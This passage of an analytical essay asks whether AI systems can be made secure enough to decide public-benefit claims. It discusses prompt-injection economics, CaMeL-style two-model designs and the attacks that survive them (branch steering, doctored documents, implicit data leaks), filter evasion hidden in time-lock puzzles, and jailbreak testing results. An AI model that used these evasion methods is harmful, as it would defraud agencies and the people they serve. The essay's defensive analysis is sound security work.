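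An attacker's potential gain also depends on how many agencies the attack works against. Vassilev warns, in remarks that NIST published, that once hackers find a flaw in one company's system, someone usually soon exploits it in another with the same weakness. If 20 agencies used the same model and each noticed the attack only after 500 false awards, a gang could make £20 million. It would make less if agencies warned each other promptly.

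### Where the method runs into trouble

A real agency would have little basis for estimating how likely a reusable attack is. HSE can estimate the risk from gas appliances by counting deaths over several years, but a count of past attacks would be a weaker guide to future ones because attackers look for new ways in.

Early detection partly solves this problem, because the agency no longer needs to know the probability so precisely. Even if a reusable attack were certain to appear every year, it would cost the agency £1 million a year. The agency could also measure how quickly it detects attacks by having a red team submit false claims and counting how many get through before staff notice.

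That reply assumes the agency can fix a vulnerability once it finds it. If attackers found a new method every month, the yearly loss would be £12 million, almost as much as the £12.5 million saved on staff. A patch might block one form of words but not a close variant, and the agency would then have to return claims to caseworkers while it worked on a better fix. It could do that only if it had kept enough caseworkers, which would reduce the saving. An agency that had dismissed most of them could detect an attack quickly and still be unable to stop paying false claims without also stopping payments on honest ones.

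Attackers who don't want money are harder to deter. A hostile state might make the benefits system refuse 50,000 eligible people just before an election, even though the operation would lose money. States have limited staff and other targets, so raising the cost of an attack may still deter some of them. But Vassilev aims to make attacks cost more than attackers can afford, and a state can afford more than any gang, so a programme that deterred every criminal could still leave the most capable attackers able to attack.

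The method is weakest where a single loss is irreparable, because an expected loss treats a rare disaster as equivalent to frequent small harms with the same average toll. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that an attacker turns an automated weapon on 50 people. The expected toll is half a death per year, fewer than many industries cause. Yet Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) proposes that an industrial accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if it is more likely than 1 in 5,000 per year, and the weapon's risk is 50 times that. HSE wrote this criterion for major industrial sites, and a government at war might accept more risk. HSE also believes that society finds some risks unacceptable because their consequences would be too extreme, "however small the likelihood". A government that applied HSE's whole framework, including its upper limit, would therefore withhold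 some decisions from AI systems even if the average loss looked small.

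## The case for limiting what a subverted system can do

The benefits agency can only guess how likely a successful attack is, but it can limit the damage. If ordinary software outside the model blocks payments above a total of £6 million a day, no letter can make the model pay out £40 million in a day. People who hold the third view want public trust to rest on limits like this, which still work after an attacker has taken control of the model.

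A limit on what a subverted system can do works even against attacks nobody has thought of, whereas a test covers only the attacks the testers try. Outsiders can also understand such a limit. A member of Parliament can ask how much the system could pay out in a day at most and have someone check the answer, but would struggle to judge a supplier's claim that its model resists 99% of attacks.

### Four limits on the benefits system

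Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the powers that its task requires. The model that assesses a claim needs to read only that claimant's file, so the agency should withhold the power to open other people's files, change bank details or send emails. Natanzi and Tang list least privilege among the defences for AI systems that operate other software, along with human approval and a log of every transaction.

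Separation of duties means that no person or program can complete a sensitive transaction alone. Many offices have one clerk approve an invoice and another pay it. In the benefits agency, the model could assess the claim while a separate program, which never reads the claimant's letters, confirms the claimant's identity and releases the money. An employee who wants to change the settings should likewise need a colleague's approval. The separation achieves little if the same trick can fool both parties.

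A daily spending cap limits the damage when the other protections fail. The agency receives about 2,700 claims on an ordinary day, worth £5.4 million if it approved them all, so a cap of £6 million would rarely affect honest claimants. If a gang sent in 20,000 false claims in one day, the system would stop paying after about 3,000 awards and leave the rest for staff. But a patient gang could stay under the cap and take £73 million a year by sending in 100 false claims a day, so the agency also needs a way to find slow attacks. Saboteurs could also use up the day's allowance to make honest claimants wait.

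The fourth limit is a delay before any step that is hard to reverse. Suppose the agency sends a notice 28 days before it stops anyone's payments. If a hostile state made the system cancel 50,000 awards just before an election, people would get notices before they lost any money, and their complaints would alert the agency. The delay would cost about £150 for each award that the agency was right to stop. Delaying new awards is harder to justify, because some households would have no income while they waited.

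### Keeping a letter from choosing an action

Besides restricting what the whole system can do, engineers can restrict what a document can make it do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes that once a model has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger a consequential action. The paper describes six designs that follow this principle to some degree. In the simplest, the model only picks from a fixed menu of actions and never sees the results. In another, it commits to a list of actions before it reads anything from outside.

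In 2023, Simon Willison proposed a more flexible design that uses two models. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools, meaning other software, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich built on this split in CaMeL, published in 2025. David C called their paper one of the first major publications on mitigating prompt injection through design.

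Suppose a caseworker at the benefits agency asks a system like CaMeL to check whether a claimant's income is below the limit and to record the result. The privileged model receives the request but none of the claimant's documents. It writes a short program to fetch the payslip, extract the monthly income, compare it with the limit and record the result. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. When it reaches the step that extracts the income, it gives the payslip to the quarantined model and stores the reply without showing it to the privileged model. The interpreter also tags each piece of data to show, for instance, whether it came from a private source, and can refuse an action if the tags show that it would break a rule.

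Security researchers call the resulting guarantee control flow integrity. The program fixes which actions can run, in what order and under what conditions. An instruction in the payslip to change a bank account has no effect, because the program has no such step and the quarantined model has no tools. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally analyzes the two-model design and also concludes that an injection cannot add a tool call.

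The guarantee depends on the caseworker's request being honest, since the privileged model will obey whatever it contains, and on the interpreter and its rules having no serious flaws. The privileged model also has to foresee the necessary steps without seeing the documents. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, identify this as a fundamental limitation when the untrusted data itself specifies what to do next. A request to "do whatever the tribunal's letter requires" would have this problem.

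Control flow integrity also doesn't protect the values the program works with. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that emails a day's schedule to someone's boss. Hostile text in the calendar can't make the assistant email anyone else, but it can change what the boss reads. Similarly, a doctored payslip might make the quarantined model report an income of £400 instead of £1,400, and the program would then apply the agency's rule correctly and approve the claim.

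Tags help with some of these problems, mainly by keeping private data from going where it shouldn't. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* includes a leak that tags miss if they track data but not the program's choices. Suppose the agency's program sends one standard letter if a file mentions a criminal record and a different one if it doesn't. Neither letter quotes the file, but anyone who sees which letter arrived learns whether the file mentions a record.

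Garby (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reports that FIDES, a system similar to CaMeL, leaves this gap open by design to remain usable. FIDES also has an option to let yes-or-no answers and choices from a short list past its rules, because such small values can have only limited influence. Its developers left this option off in their own evaluation. The reasoning behind it would not help a benefits office, where a yes or a no is the whole decision.

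### What CaMeL can still do

Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. This is a hard case for the design because the privileged model has to write its whole program without seeing the screen. On OSWorld, a set of realistic computer tasks, the adapted system kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models without such restrictions. A task counted as solved if any of a set number of attempts succeeded, so an agent with only one attempt could do worse.

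Much of the difficulty comes from having to plan for everything that might appear on the screen. CaMeL's programs averaged 52 lines and about 5 tool calls in AgentDojo, an earlier test in which agents use a small set of well-defined tools. The programs for OSWorld averaged 213 lines and 41 calls, and roughly half of their steps were fallbacks that never ran in a given attempt. The benefits agency's work is closer to AgentDojo's because every claim goes through much the same procedure, so the agency could write the program once and have engineers inspect it.

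Foerster and colleagues also identified an attack that works within the guarantee, which they call branch steering. The attacker deceives the quarantined model about what is on the screen, and the program then follows an existing path that suits the attacker. The researchers tried two defences, one that compares the model's answer with the web page's underlying code and another that asks a second model. Both can only make the attack less likely to work. They tested a weaker version of CaMeL, without its rules about data, but they argue that such rules are difficult to apply to an action as general as a mouse click.

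A stricter design would suit the benefits agency better. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe one in which a separate copy of the model reads each document and can return only a number or a yes-or-no answer. In their example, a system searches for invoices. A hostile file could trick the model into counting it as an invoice, but the attacker could have got the same result with a real invoice. In the benefits agency, an altered medical letter could misstate the claimant's illness but could not affect how the system read the payslip or anyone else's claim.

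This would reduce prompt injection to something like forgery, which benefit offices have always had to deal with. That's a considerable gain, but a false medical letter could still be worth £2,000, and thousands of people could send one. So the agency also needs a way to find wrong decisions after the system has made them.

### Elections on computers that nobody fully trusts

Election officials have worked on this problem for two decades. The National Academies' *Securing the Vote* (2018), a study of American elections, found that there is no realistic way to fully secure the computers that record and count votes. The committee recommended audits that can show whether the result is right without anyone having to trust the equipment, and did not conclude that officials should stop using it.

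The idea behind this is software independence, which Rivest and Wack (2006) defined in *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*, a draft for the US body that was writing standards for voting machines. A voting system is software-independent if an unnoticed software fault can't change the outcome without leaving people some way to find out. Rivest (2008), in a paper of the same title, suggests imagining that an attacker can secretly replace any of the software. If the attacker could then rig the election without fear of detection, the system depends on its software.

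A touch-screen machine that stores votes only in its memory fails this test. If someone alters the software, there is no other record of how people voted, and a recount only repeats what the machine recorded. A scanner that counts paper ballots passes. Its software might still miscount, but officials can follow Rivest's maxim, "Verify the election results, not the voting system", by comparing the scanner's totals with the paper.

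He also distinguishes a strong form, in which officials can correct a wrong outcome without holding the election again. Paper ballots make this possible because officials can count them by hand. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) says that computers are good at counting but "not good at producing evidence that they have counted correctly".

Paper alone doesn't make an election trustworthy. *A Declaration of Software Independence* (2023) formally defines a system as software independent only relative to a stated set of audits. Officials also have to keep the ballots complete and intact, because an attacker who can swap boxes of ballots doesn't need to touch the software. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) gives this requirement as the reason some paper systems can't produce convincing evidence either.

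### An audit of 96 ballots

Officials can usually check an election result by hand-counting a small random sample of the ballots. A risk-limiting audit keeps drawing ballots until there is strong evidence that the reported winner won, and if that evidence doesn't emerge, it goes on to a full hand count. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will stop early when the reported outcome is wrong, whether because of a bug, a mistake or fraud. With a 10% limit, if the reported outcome is wrong, the audit has at least a 90% chance of correcting it.

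Lindeman and Stark (2012) work through an election with 10,000 ballots, in which the computer reports 4,000 votes for the winner and 3,500 for the runner-up. The diluted margin is the gap between them divided by the number of ballots cast, which is 500 / 10,000, or 5%. Auditors draw ballots at random and compare each one with the computer's record of it. At a 10% risk limit, they can stop after *n* ballots if

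*n* ≥ (4.8 + 1.4 × (*o*₁ + 5*o*₂ − 0.6*u*₁ − 4.4*u*₂)) / *m*

Here *m* is the diluted margin. The auditors count the ballots on which the computer overstated the winner's lead by one vote (*o*₁) or two (*o*₂), and those on which it understated the lead by one vote (*u*₁) or two (*u*₂). If they find no discrepancies, all four are zero and they need 4.8 / 0.05 = 96 ballots.

A rough calculation shows why 96 ballots are enough. Moving a vote from one candidate to the other changes the gap by two, so the computer must have misrecorded at least 250 of the 10,000 ballots, or 2.5%, to create a false lead of 500. The chance that 96 random draws miss all of them is 0.975 to the power of 96, or about 9%, which is just inside the limit. The sample size hardly depends on the size of the electorate. An election with 10 million ballots and the same 5% margin would also need a sample of about 96.

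Discrepancies make the audit longer. If the computer's record of one ballot overstates the winner's lead by a single vote, the auditors must check 124 ballots. If the computer recorded a vote for the loser as a vote for the winner, they must check 236, because a working machine should almost never do that. If such errors keep appearing, the auditors eventually count every ballot by hand, and that count replaces the reported result.

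Colorado ran these audits statewide in 2017. According to the National Academies, the pilot cost the state $90,000, and Free & Fair, which developed the software tools, invested another $100,000. The committee recommended that every state audit results this way before certifying them, which would also give elections a delay before the step that is hard to reverse. The auditors' equipment and software have to be independent of those that produced the first count, or one attack could corrupt both the count and the audit.

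### Why the same reasoning rules out internet voting

The National Academies committee that accepted insecure computers for counting votes opposed returning ballots over the internet. *New Report Identifies Steps to Secure Americans' Votes* (2018), the National Academies' announcement of the study, explains that no current technology could guarantee the secrecy, security and verifiability of a ballot sent this way. Verified Voting (2024), an American election-security group, reproduces the committee's recommendation that internet voting wait for "very robust guarantees of security and verifiability".

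The committee considered end-to-end verifiability, the best candidate for such a guarantee. It uses cryptography to let voters check that the system recorded their votes correctly and included them in the count, without revealing how anyone voted. The committee found that internet voting seems to need these methods but that they are not enough to secure it, "even in theory". An attacker might still delete or replace electronic ballots. People could also falsely claim that the system had changed their votes, and enough such claims might destroy confidence in the result before anyone could investigate them.

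Many specialists still hold this view. In January 2026, 21 computer scientists, including Rivest and Stark, signed *Internet voting is insecure and should not be used in public elections*, published by CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University. They argue that malware on voters' phones could change votes before sending them, and that one attacker could alter a very large number at once. Few voters would take the extra steps to check their votes. Those who found a fault could not prove it, and officials can't cancel an election because a few people say the system changed their votes.

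The signatories were responding to VoteSecure, software the Mobile Voting Foundation had commissioned from Free & Fair, the company behind Colorado's audit tools. In November 2025 the foundation announced that secure and verifiable mobile voting was "within reach". After other scientists criticised the design, two of its developers replied that they shared many of the critics' goals but disagreed about what is achievable when people vote unsupervised. Their position is reasonable if some people otherwise can't vote at all, but it does not provide the guarantees the National Academies asked for.

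Estonia is the usual counterexample, since its citizens have voted online for years. A commenter on the Princeton page, who claimed to be one of the signatories, replied that the Estonian system relies on national identity cards, which the United States lacks, and on trust in the authorities that issue them. The commenter added that attackers can still target voters' own computers. Years without a known disaster are some evidence in Estonia's favour, but if an attack could go undetected, they are weaker evidence than an audited paper count. The National Academies' judgement therefore still stands as expert advice, though some legislators would go against it. In February 2026 the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, opposed a Maryland bill to let people return marked ballots over the internet in municipal elections.

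A voting machine and an internet voting system can both contain hostile software, but the voting machine leaves a paper record that its software can't alter. That difference helps explain why the committee accepted the machine and rejected internet voting. A government that wants to delegate other decisions to an untrusted system would need a comparable record of what the right decision was.

### An audit of benefit decisions

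Errors in paying benefits can be easier to detect than errors in counting votes. The National Academies note that election errors are especially hard to detect because voters do not usually learn whether officials processed their votes correctly. A benefits claimant knows whether the money has arrived, so people wrongly refused because of an attack can complain, although those wrongly paid have no reason to.

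To find the wrong payments, the agency could choose decisions at random and have staff decide them again from the original documents, without seeing the model's answer. Suppose an attacker has subverted 0.1% of the year's decisions, or 1,000 out of a million. If staff correctly re-decide 3,000 cases, the chance of missing every subverted one is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%, so the agency has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. At four hours a case and £25 an hour, this would cost £300,000, a small part of the £12.5 million the system saves.

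The chance of detecting subversion depends heavily on staff re-deciding cases correctly. If they recognise only half of the subverted decisions, the chance of finding one falls from 95% to 78%, and they would have to examine about 6,000 cases to restore it. Tired or hurried reviewers might recognise even fewer.

Even a clean sample would provide less assurance than a clean election audit, because the audit protects a single outcome and the agency produces a million. If the agency found nothing wrong in 3,000 decisions, there could still be several hundred wrongful ones elsewhere. A full hand count can correct a wrong election result, but re-deciding a million claims at £100 each would cost £100 million. In practice the agency would have to find and reopen the claims that resembled the ones it had caught.

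The comparison is weakest where a decision involves judgement. Lindeman and Stark assume that every ballot has a correct interpretation, under rules that officials settle before the audit starts. That assumption roughly holds for a claimant's age or monthly income, but much less so for whether back pain prevents someone from working, a question on which two careful officials may disagree.

Suppose honest officials who re-decide such cases disagree with an uncompromised system 5% of the time. A sample of 3,000 would then produce about 150 disagreements, and an attack on 0.1% of decisions would add about three. The total varies by a dozen or so between samples by chance, so nobody would notice three more. Even if the agency knew the ordinary rate of disagreement exactly, it would have to re-decide roughly 190,000 cases to detect the attack statistically. That would cost £19 million, more than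 the system saves. Staff might still spot an attack from something odd in a particular letter.

The records also differ, because a voter's mark on a ballot is the vote, whereas a medical letter is only evidence of an illness and may be false. Auditors who reread a convincing forgery will reach the same wrong decision as the model, so they would still have to confirm important facts with doctors and employers.

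### What the limits cost

Critics can say that a system confined this tightly can no longer do the work that made it useful. Supporters concede part of this. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues write that their designs deliberately prevent agents from carrying out arbitrary tasks, and they doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. Garby calls the built-in division between two models a rigid design choice. A design that lets an AI system return only a number or a yes or no is poorly suited to someone who wants the system to run a whole department.

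The loss is smaller for routine work. Suppose a fifth of the agency's claims depend on judgement and go to caseworkers, while the system decides the rest within the limits. The agency would save £10 million instead of £12.5 million, or £9.7 million after paying for the audit. If nine-tenths of the claims depended on judgement, it would save £1.25 million, and the audit would cost almost a quarter of that. The objection is therefore strongest against delegating discretionary decisions, which are also the hardest to audit.

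Limits may also weaken over time. When a backlog grows, raising the daily cap or shortening the notice period is an easy way to clear it, and each exception may look harmless. Garby argues that reviewers should pay closest attention to the places where a secure design relaxes its own guarantee. For a public body, relaxing a limit should therefore require the same recorded decision by a named official as accepting any other risk. An official who raises the cap from £6 million to £20 million a day has accepted that a subverted system may pay out £14 million more each day.

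## Whether full security is impossible or only not yet achieved

People who say that AI "can't be secured" may mean that no perfect defence can exist, that nobody could build one at an acceptable cost, or that nobody has built one yet. If a perfect defence can't exist, a government that waits for full security before delegating decisions to AI will never delegate them. If the obstacle is cost, whether to delegate a decision will depend on what an attacker could gain from it. If researchers haven't found the defence yet, it makes sense to wait and pay for more research.

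Vassilev makes the strongest of these claims. His proof appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, and NIST quoted him as saying it shows that "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". If he is right, no amount of money or research will produce a finite set of guardrails that resists every adversarial prompt.

### Vassilev's proof

The proof begins with a policy, meaning an organisation's decision about which prompts are unacceptable. Prompts can be any length, so there are infinitely many. Vassilev argues that a policy must also block infinitely many. If there were a longest blocked prompt, someone could add a harmless sentence about the weather to the front, and the policy would have to block the longer prompt too.

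Vassilev then models the guardrails as a checker that receives a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts them only if the statement is true and the proof is valid. The statement might be that a certain prompt is unacceptable under the policy. Vassilev aims to show that, for every checker, there is a true statement it can't confirm, whatever proof it receives.

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent, finite set of rules that can express ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev uses a later version by Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs. It applies to statements of the form "every program that outputs this prompt is more than *n* bits long", where *n* is a fixed number, such as one million. The statement is false for a prompt that repeats one word a billion times, because a very short program can output that. It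 is true for most very long strings of random letters, because a program that outputs such a string has to contain more or less all of it. Only finitely many programs are a million bits long or shorter, and each outputs at most one prompt. The policy blocks infinitely many prompts, so the statement must be true for infinitely many blocked prompts.

A program could search through all the blocked prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof that some prompt needs a program of more than a million bits, then output that prompt. The search program is short. It might have a fixed part of 10,000 bits, plus about 20 bits to store the number one million. If it ever stopped, a program of 10,020 bits would have output a prompt that no program of a million bits or fewer can output. That is a contradiction, so the search never stops. The checker therefore can't confirm for any specific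 prompt that it needs more than a million bits, although infinitely many do.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy and jailbreak the system.

### Why the conclusion does not follow

Chaitin's argument is sound, but the statement that the checker can't confirm is about the length of a program, not about whether the prompt is harmful. Suppose the benefits agency blocks every document that contains the word "override". The theorem holds for this policy, because for infinitely many of these documents no checker can prove that a short program couldn't output them. A few lines of ordinary code can still block every document that contains the word.

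The prompts in the proof are not examples of successful attacks either. Vassilev defines the set his program searches as the prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so the guardrails have already stopped every prompt it considers. A more charitable reading is that the set contains every prompt the guardrails *ought* to stop. The guardrails might then miss some, but the proof gives no reason to think so, because it still only establishes an unprovable fact about program length.

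A filter that refuses every prompt is a counterexample to the conclusion as Vassilev states it, because the filter is finite, with only one rule, and no attack gets past it. The filter is useless, since a benefits agency that rejected every document would never pay anyone. A sound theorem would have to exclude it by requiring the guardrails to let at least some honest requests through, a condition Vassilev's theorem lacks.

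He also offers a version for real models, which can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as the context window. This limit makes the number of possible prompts finite. Someone could in principle list every prompt with the right response beside it, so logic alone doesn't rule out a perfect filter.

The proof of this version considers two cases. In the first, short programs can output every blocked prompt, so the statement about program length is false for all of those prompts. The theorem requires a *true* statement that the checker can't confirm. Vassilev counts it as satisfied because the checker doesn't confirm the statement, but a working checker shouldn't confirm a false statement. In the second case, Chaitin's argument can still work for some values of *n*, but it again only shows something about program length. This case can't occur once *n* is somewhat larger than the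 longest possible prompt, because a program can output any prompt by containing a copy of it, which makes the statement false for every prompt.

Nobody could actually write the list. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000⁵⁰⁰, or 10²⁵⁰⁰, possible letters of 500 tokens, whereas the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Vassilev similarly writes that Earth doesn't have the resources to test every prompt that fits in a modern context window. This is a good argument that exhaustive testing would take too many resources, but it doesn't show that a perfect defence is impossible.

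The best-known reply, Majumdar and Chavan's *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), accepts the theorem but disputes how much it matters, because the theorem covers only fixed defences and real defenders keep updating theirs. Vassilev also recommends updating defences, so the disagreement is small.

His practical advice doesn't depend on the proof, and his discussion of ambiguity supports it better. A request to explain how people break bank encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief, and a filter may be unable to tell which. This ambiguity is a good reason to expect that any practical set of rules will miss something, but the reason comes from experience with language and filters, and better filters could weaken it.

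### What a perfect gatekeeper would have to do

Other researchers have proved limits that do concern harmful behaviour. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines an AI assistant that writes small programs and a gatekeeper that reads each one and decides whether to run it. A program must never perform a certain forbidden action, which he calls opening the safe.

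One program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. According to Goldbach's conjecture no such number exists, but mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted this, so nobody can currently certify that the program will never open the safe. Someone may settle the conjecture one day, but no gatekeeper can certify every harmless program and reject all the others. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A perfect gatekeeper would provide such a procedure, because anyone could submit a program that runs another program and opens the safe if that one stops. The gatekeeper would certify the submitted program only if the other program never stops.

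Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct a safe program that a given reliable rulebook can't certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under that rulebook and opens the safe if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the program would find it and open the safe, which would make the certificate wrong. A reliable rulebook never issues a wrong certificate, so the search never succeeds and the safe stays shut.

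In both examples the gatekeeper's mistake is to hold back a harmless program. A gatekeeper that ran only certified programs would never allow the safe to open. Perfect security is therefore possible under this rule, but not together with perfect usefulness. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) contains a similar result, that no algorithmic guardrail can block every dangerous program without also blocking some harmless ones. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to the outputs of language models and leaves policy writers to choose which errors to accept. It also considers the consequences when a cautious policy may exclude things needed for safety. That is a serious question for a benefits agency, where caution can mean wrongful refusals.

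A time limit makes the problem solvable, though solving it may take a lot of computation. If programs may run for only an hour, the gatekeeper can run each one in isolation for an hour and see what it does. Pérez-Acle proves that no gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster than this in the worst case. A program could compute the gatekeeper's verdict on itself and then do the opposite, so any verdict that arrived before the hour was up would be wrong. His simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggest that such programs rarely arise by chance, but an attacker would write one deliberately.

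The gatekeeper can avoid much of the problem because it does not have to judge every possible program. It only needs a list that contains everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. The benefits agency needs perhaps a few dozen procedures, and engineers could check those one at a time. This is another reason to limit a system to a fixed set of actions.

### Filters that are weaker than the model

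A company that puts a filter in front of a large model usually wants the filter to use much less computation than the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that in some cases no such filter can block every harmful prompt. Unlike Vassilev, they require the filter to be useful, meaning that it nearly always accepts an innocent user's prompts. Their main result also depends on the unproved assumption that time-lock puzzles exist.

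A time-lock puzzle hides a message that anyone can read, but only after a set amount of computing. In the kind that Ball and colleagues use, the solver takes a number *r* and squares it *t* times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a number *n*. The answer is

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

where *n* is the product of two secret prime numbers. Cryptographers believe that a solver who doesn't know the primes has to do the squarings one after another, even with many computers.

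The sender chose the primes, so they can take a shortcut. Suppose *n* is 5 × 11 = 55, *r* is 2 and *t* is 10. Squaring ten times gives 16. The sender can instead divide the exponent, 2¹⁰ = 1,024, by (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40 and keep the remainder, 24. The remainder of 2²⁴ after division by 55 is also 16. If *t* were a trillion, the solver would need a trillion squarings, but the sender's exponent would still be below 40. Real puzzles use enormous primes, which nobody can find from *n* in a reasonable time.

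In the proof, the model has enough time to solve a puzzle, but the filter does not. If a harmful request is hidden inside the puzzle, the filter can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one, but the model can recover the request and carry it out. A filter that runs much faster than the model therefore can't block these prompts without also blocking innocent ones.

This shows that such a model could exist, but Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the one they construct may behave in a contrived way. It has to look for hidden puzzles, solve them and carry out whatever it finds, and nobody would design a benefits system to do that. They reply that weaknesses that looked artificial in cryptography have often led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from contracts on Ethereum, a digital currency platform. This history is a good reason for caution, but it isn't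 evidence that today's models have this weakness.

They also prove versions that hold against much slower filters, including practically any that an agency could run. These versions need weaker assumptions. One requires only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The other requires that public-key encryption works, which online banking already relies on. In both, however, the model must either share a secret with the attacker or hold the private half of a pair of keys. This matters to the benefits agency mainly if someone could have tampered with the model before delivery. In that case, no filter on incoming documents could be guaranteed to catch the ones that the attacker meant for the model.

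Ball and colleagues prove a similar limit for filters that check a model's answers, but only where harm is hard to recognise. Ordinary code can easily tell whether a payment would take the day's total above £6 million, so their result doesn't apply to a spending cap. Checking whether the answer "eligible" is correct is much harder, because the filter would have to assess the claim again.

The main result wouldn't apply if an agency used a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues object that the agency would then hardly need the untrusted model, and conclude that safety has to come from inside a model, not only from filters around it. Their proof shows that less powerful filters can't be relied on for every possible model, but it doesn't rule out a secure model or a system that limits what an insecure model can do.

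### When every attack gets fixed but one is always open

Majumdar and Chavan model repeated rounds of security testing, in which testers look for attacks that still work and engineers repair the weaknesses the testers find. They assume that every working attack has at least some minimum chance of being found in each round, that repairs work, and that later updates don't undo them.

If there are *N* possible attacks and the minimum chance of discovery is *ε*, the chance that any attack is still open after *t* rounds is at most

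*N* × (1 − *ε*)^*t*

If there are 10,000 attacks and each has a 1% chance of being discovered per round, the defenders can be 95% sure they have closed them all after 1,215 rounds. That would take a little over three years with daily rounds and 23 years with weekly ones.

To meet the 1% requirement, the testers have to find an average of at least 100 attacks per round while all 10,000 are open. If even a tiny share of the 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible letters were attacks, no team could find 1% of them in a round, so the defenders would need repairs that each stop a whole family of related attacks. Suppose the 10,000 attacks fall into 100 families of 100, and the testers try one attack at random in each round. Majumdar and Chavan's formulas give an average of about 98,000 rounds to close all the attacks if each repair stops one attack, and about 519 if each repair stops a family.

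The outcome is different if the possible attacks are endless. Suppose engineers number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, and close one per round. Every attack is eventually closed, but after any number of rounds the next one on the list is still open. A defender can therefore truthfully promise to fix every attack eventually, even though an attacker who keeps looking can always find one that still works.

The benefits agency has some control over which situation it is in. If it accepts only short documents in a fixed format and gives the model no new tools, the number of possible attacks stays finite and may become manageable. Longer documents and extra tools make new attacks possible. Majumdar and Chavan note that further training can weaken a model's earlier protection, which would contradict their assumption that repairs last. If the agency's supplier replaces the model every few months, the agency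 may have to repeat much of the work each time.

Majumdar and Chavan then ask how much a defender should spend. In the second part of their model, an attacker and a defender race to find the same weakness. The attacker gives up when

*m* × *μ* ≥ *v* × *r* / *c*

Here *m* is the rate at which the defender finds weaknesses before an attacker uses them, and *μ* is the rate at which the defender repairs weaknesses an attacker has used. The attacker's gain per unit of time while the attack works is *v*, *r* is how productive the attacker's search is, and *c* is the cost of each unit of search effort.

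In their main example, the right-hand side is 4. If *m* and *μ* are both 1, the attacker wins half the time, and doubling both would be enough to deter the attack. But if the prize were 100 times as large, the product of the two rates would have to be 100 times as large too. A defence that protects small grants could therefore fail to protect a £50 million contract. In the model, it is sometimes best to tolerate some successful attacks, because preventing them would cost more than the attacks do. Majumdar and Chavan chose their numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from real attacks, so the model can't be used to determine which public decisions are affordable to protect.

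### What testers have found

The mathematics doesn't settle whether a useful and sufficiently secure system could exist. The claim that nobody has built one is based on tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, describes two years of its testing in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The institute found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a range of malicious requests, in every system whose safeguards it tested. The jailbroken systems gave forbidden answers about as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

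Some safeguards had become much harder to break. The institute compared how two leading models, released six months apart, handled requests for help misusing biology. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a jailbreak to one of them, using a publicly known weakness. The other took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. The institute credits such progress to extra layers of protection and faster repair of known weaknesses.

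The improvement was uneven. Biological misuse is among the areas companies defend most heavily, and the institute often found that other malicious requests got through much more easily. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some recent systems. Models whose internals are public were especially hard to protect, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't fix copies that other people hold.

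In a public attack competition, more capable models were not reliably more secure, and differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). The UK AI Security Institute thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work a company puts into them. If so, a government can't expect models to become secure just by becoming more capable, but it could make spending on security a condition of its contracts.

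These tests measured whether a model would answer forbidden questions, not whether it would wrongly award a benefit. The institute also cautions that an answer may be inaccurate or of no use to a novice, so a successful jailbreak doesn't necessarily lead to harm. Even so, specialists found a jailbreak every time they looked for one. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) that adaptive attackers had also defeated 12 published defences.

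Seven hours of expert work still costs only £1,400, assuming £200 an hour. If the benefits agency notices a reusable attack only after 500 false awards, the attack is worth £1 million, about 700 times that cost. An attack on the agency could take more or less effort to find than a biology jailbreak, but on these figures the attacker would make a large profit even if the effort rose another 40-fold.

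### What would show that the problem is closing

The clearest sign of progress would be a sustained rise in the effort independent, adaptive attackers need to succeed. It would have to appear across many systems and kinds of request, including tasks like deciding a claim, and not only where companies have concentrated their defences. One comparison between two models can't establish such a trend. For the benefits agency, finding a reusable attack would also have to cost more than the attack could earn before staff noticed it.

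Repairs would also have to last. Majumdar and Chavan recommend following deployed systems over time to see whether repairs work, whether they also stop related attacks, and how often later updates bring back old weaknesses. They suggest testing every new version of a filter on a growing collection of known attacks, all of which it must block, and a collection of harmless prompts, all of which it must accept, so a filter that refused everything would fail.

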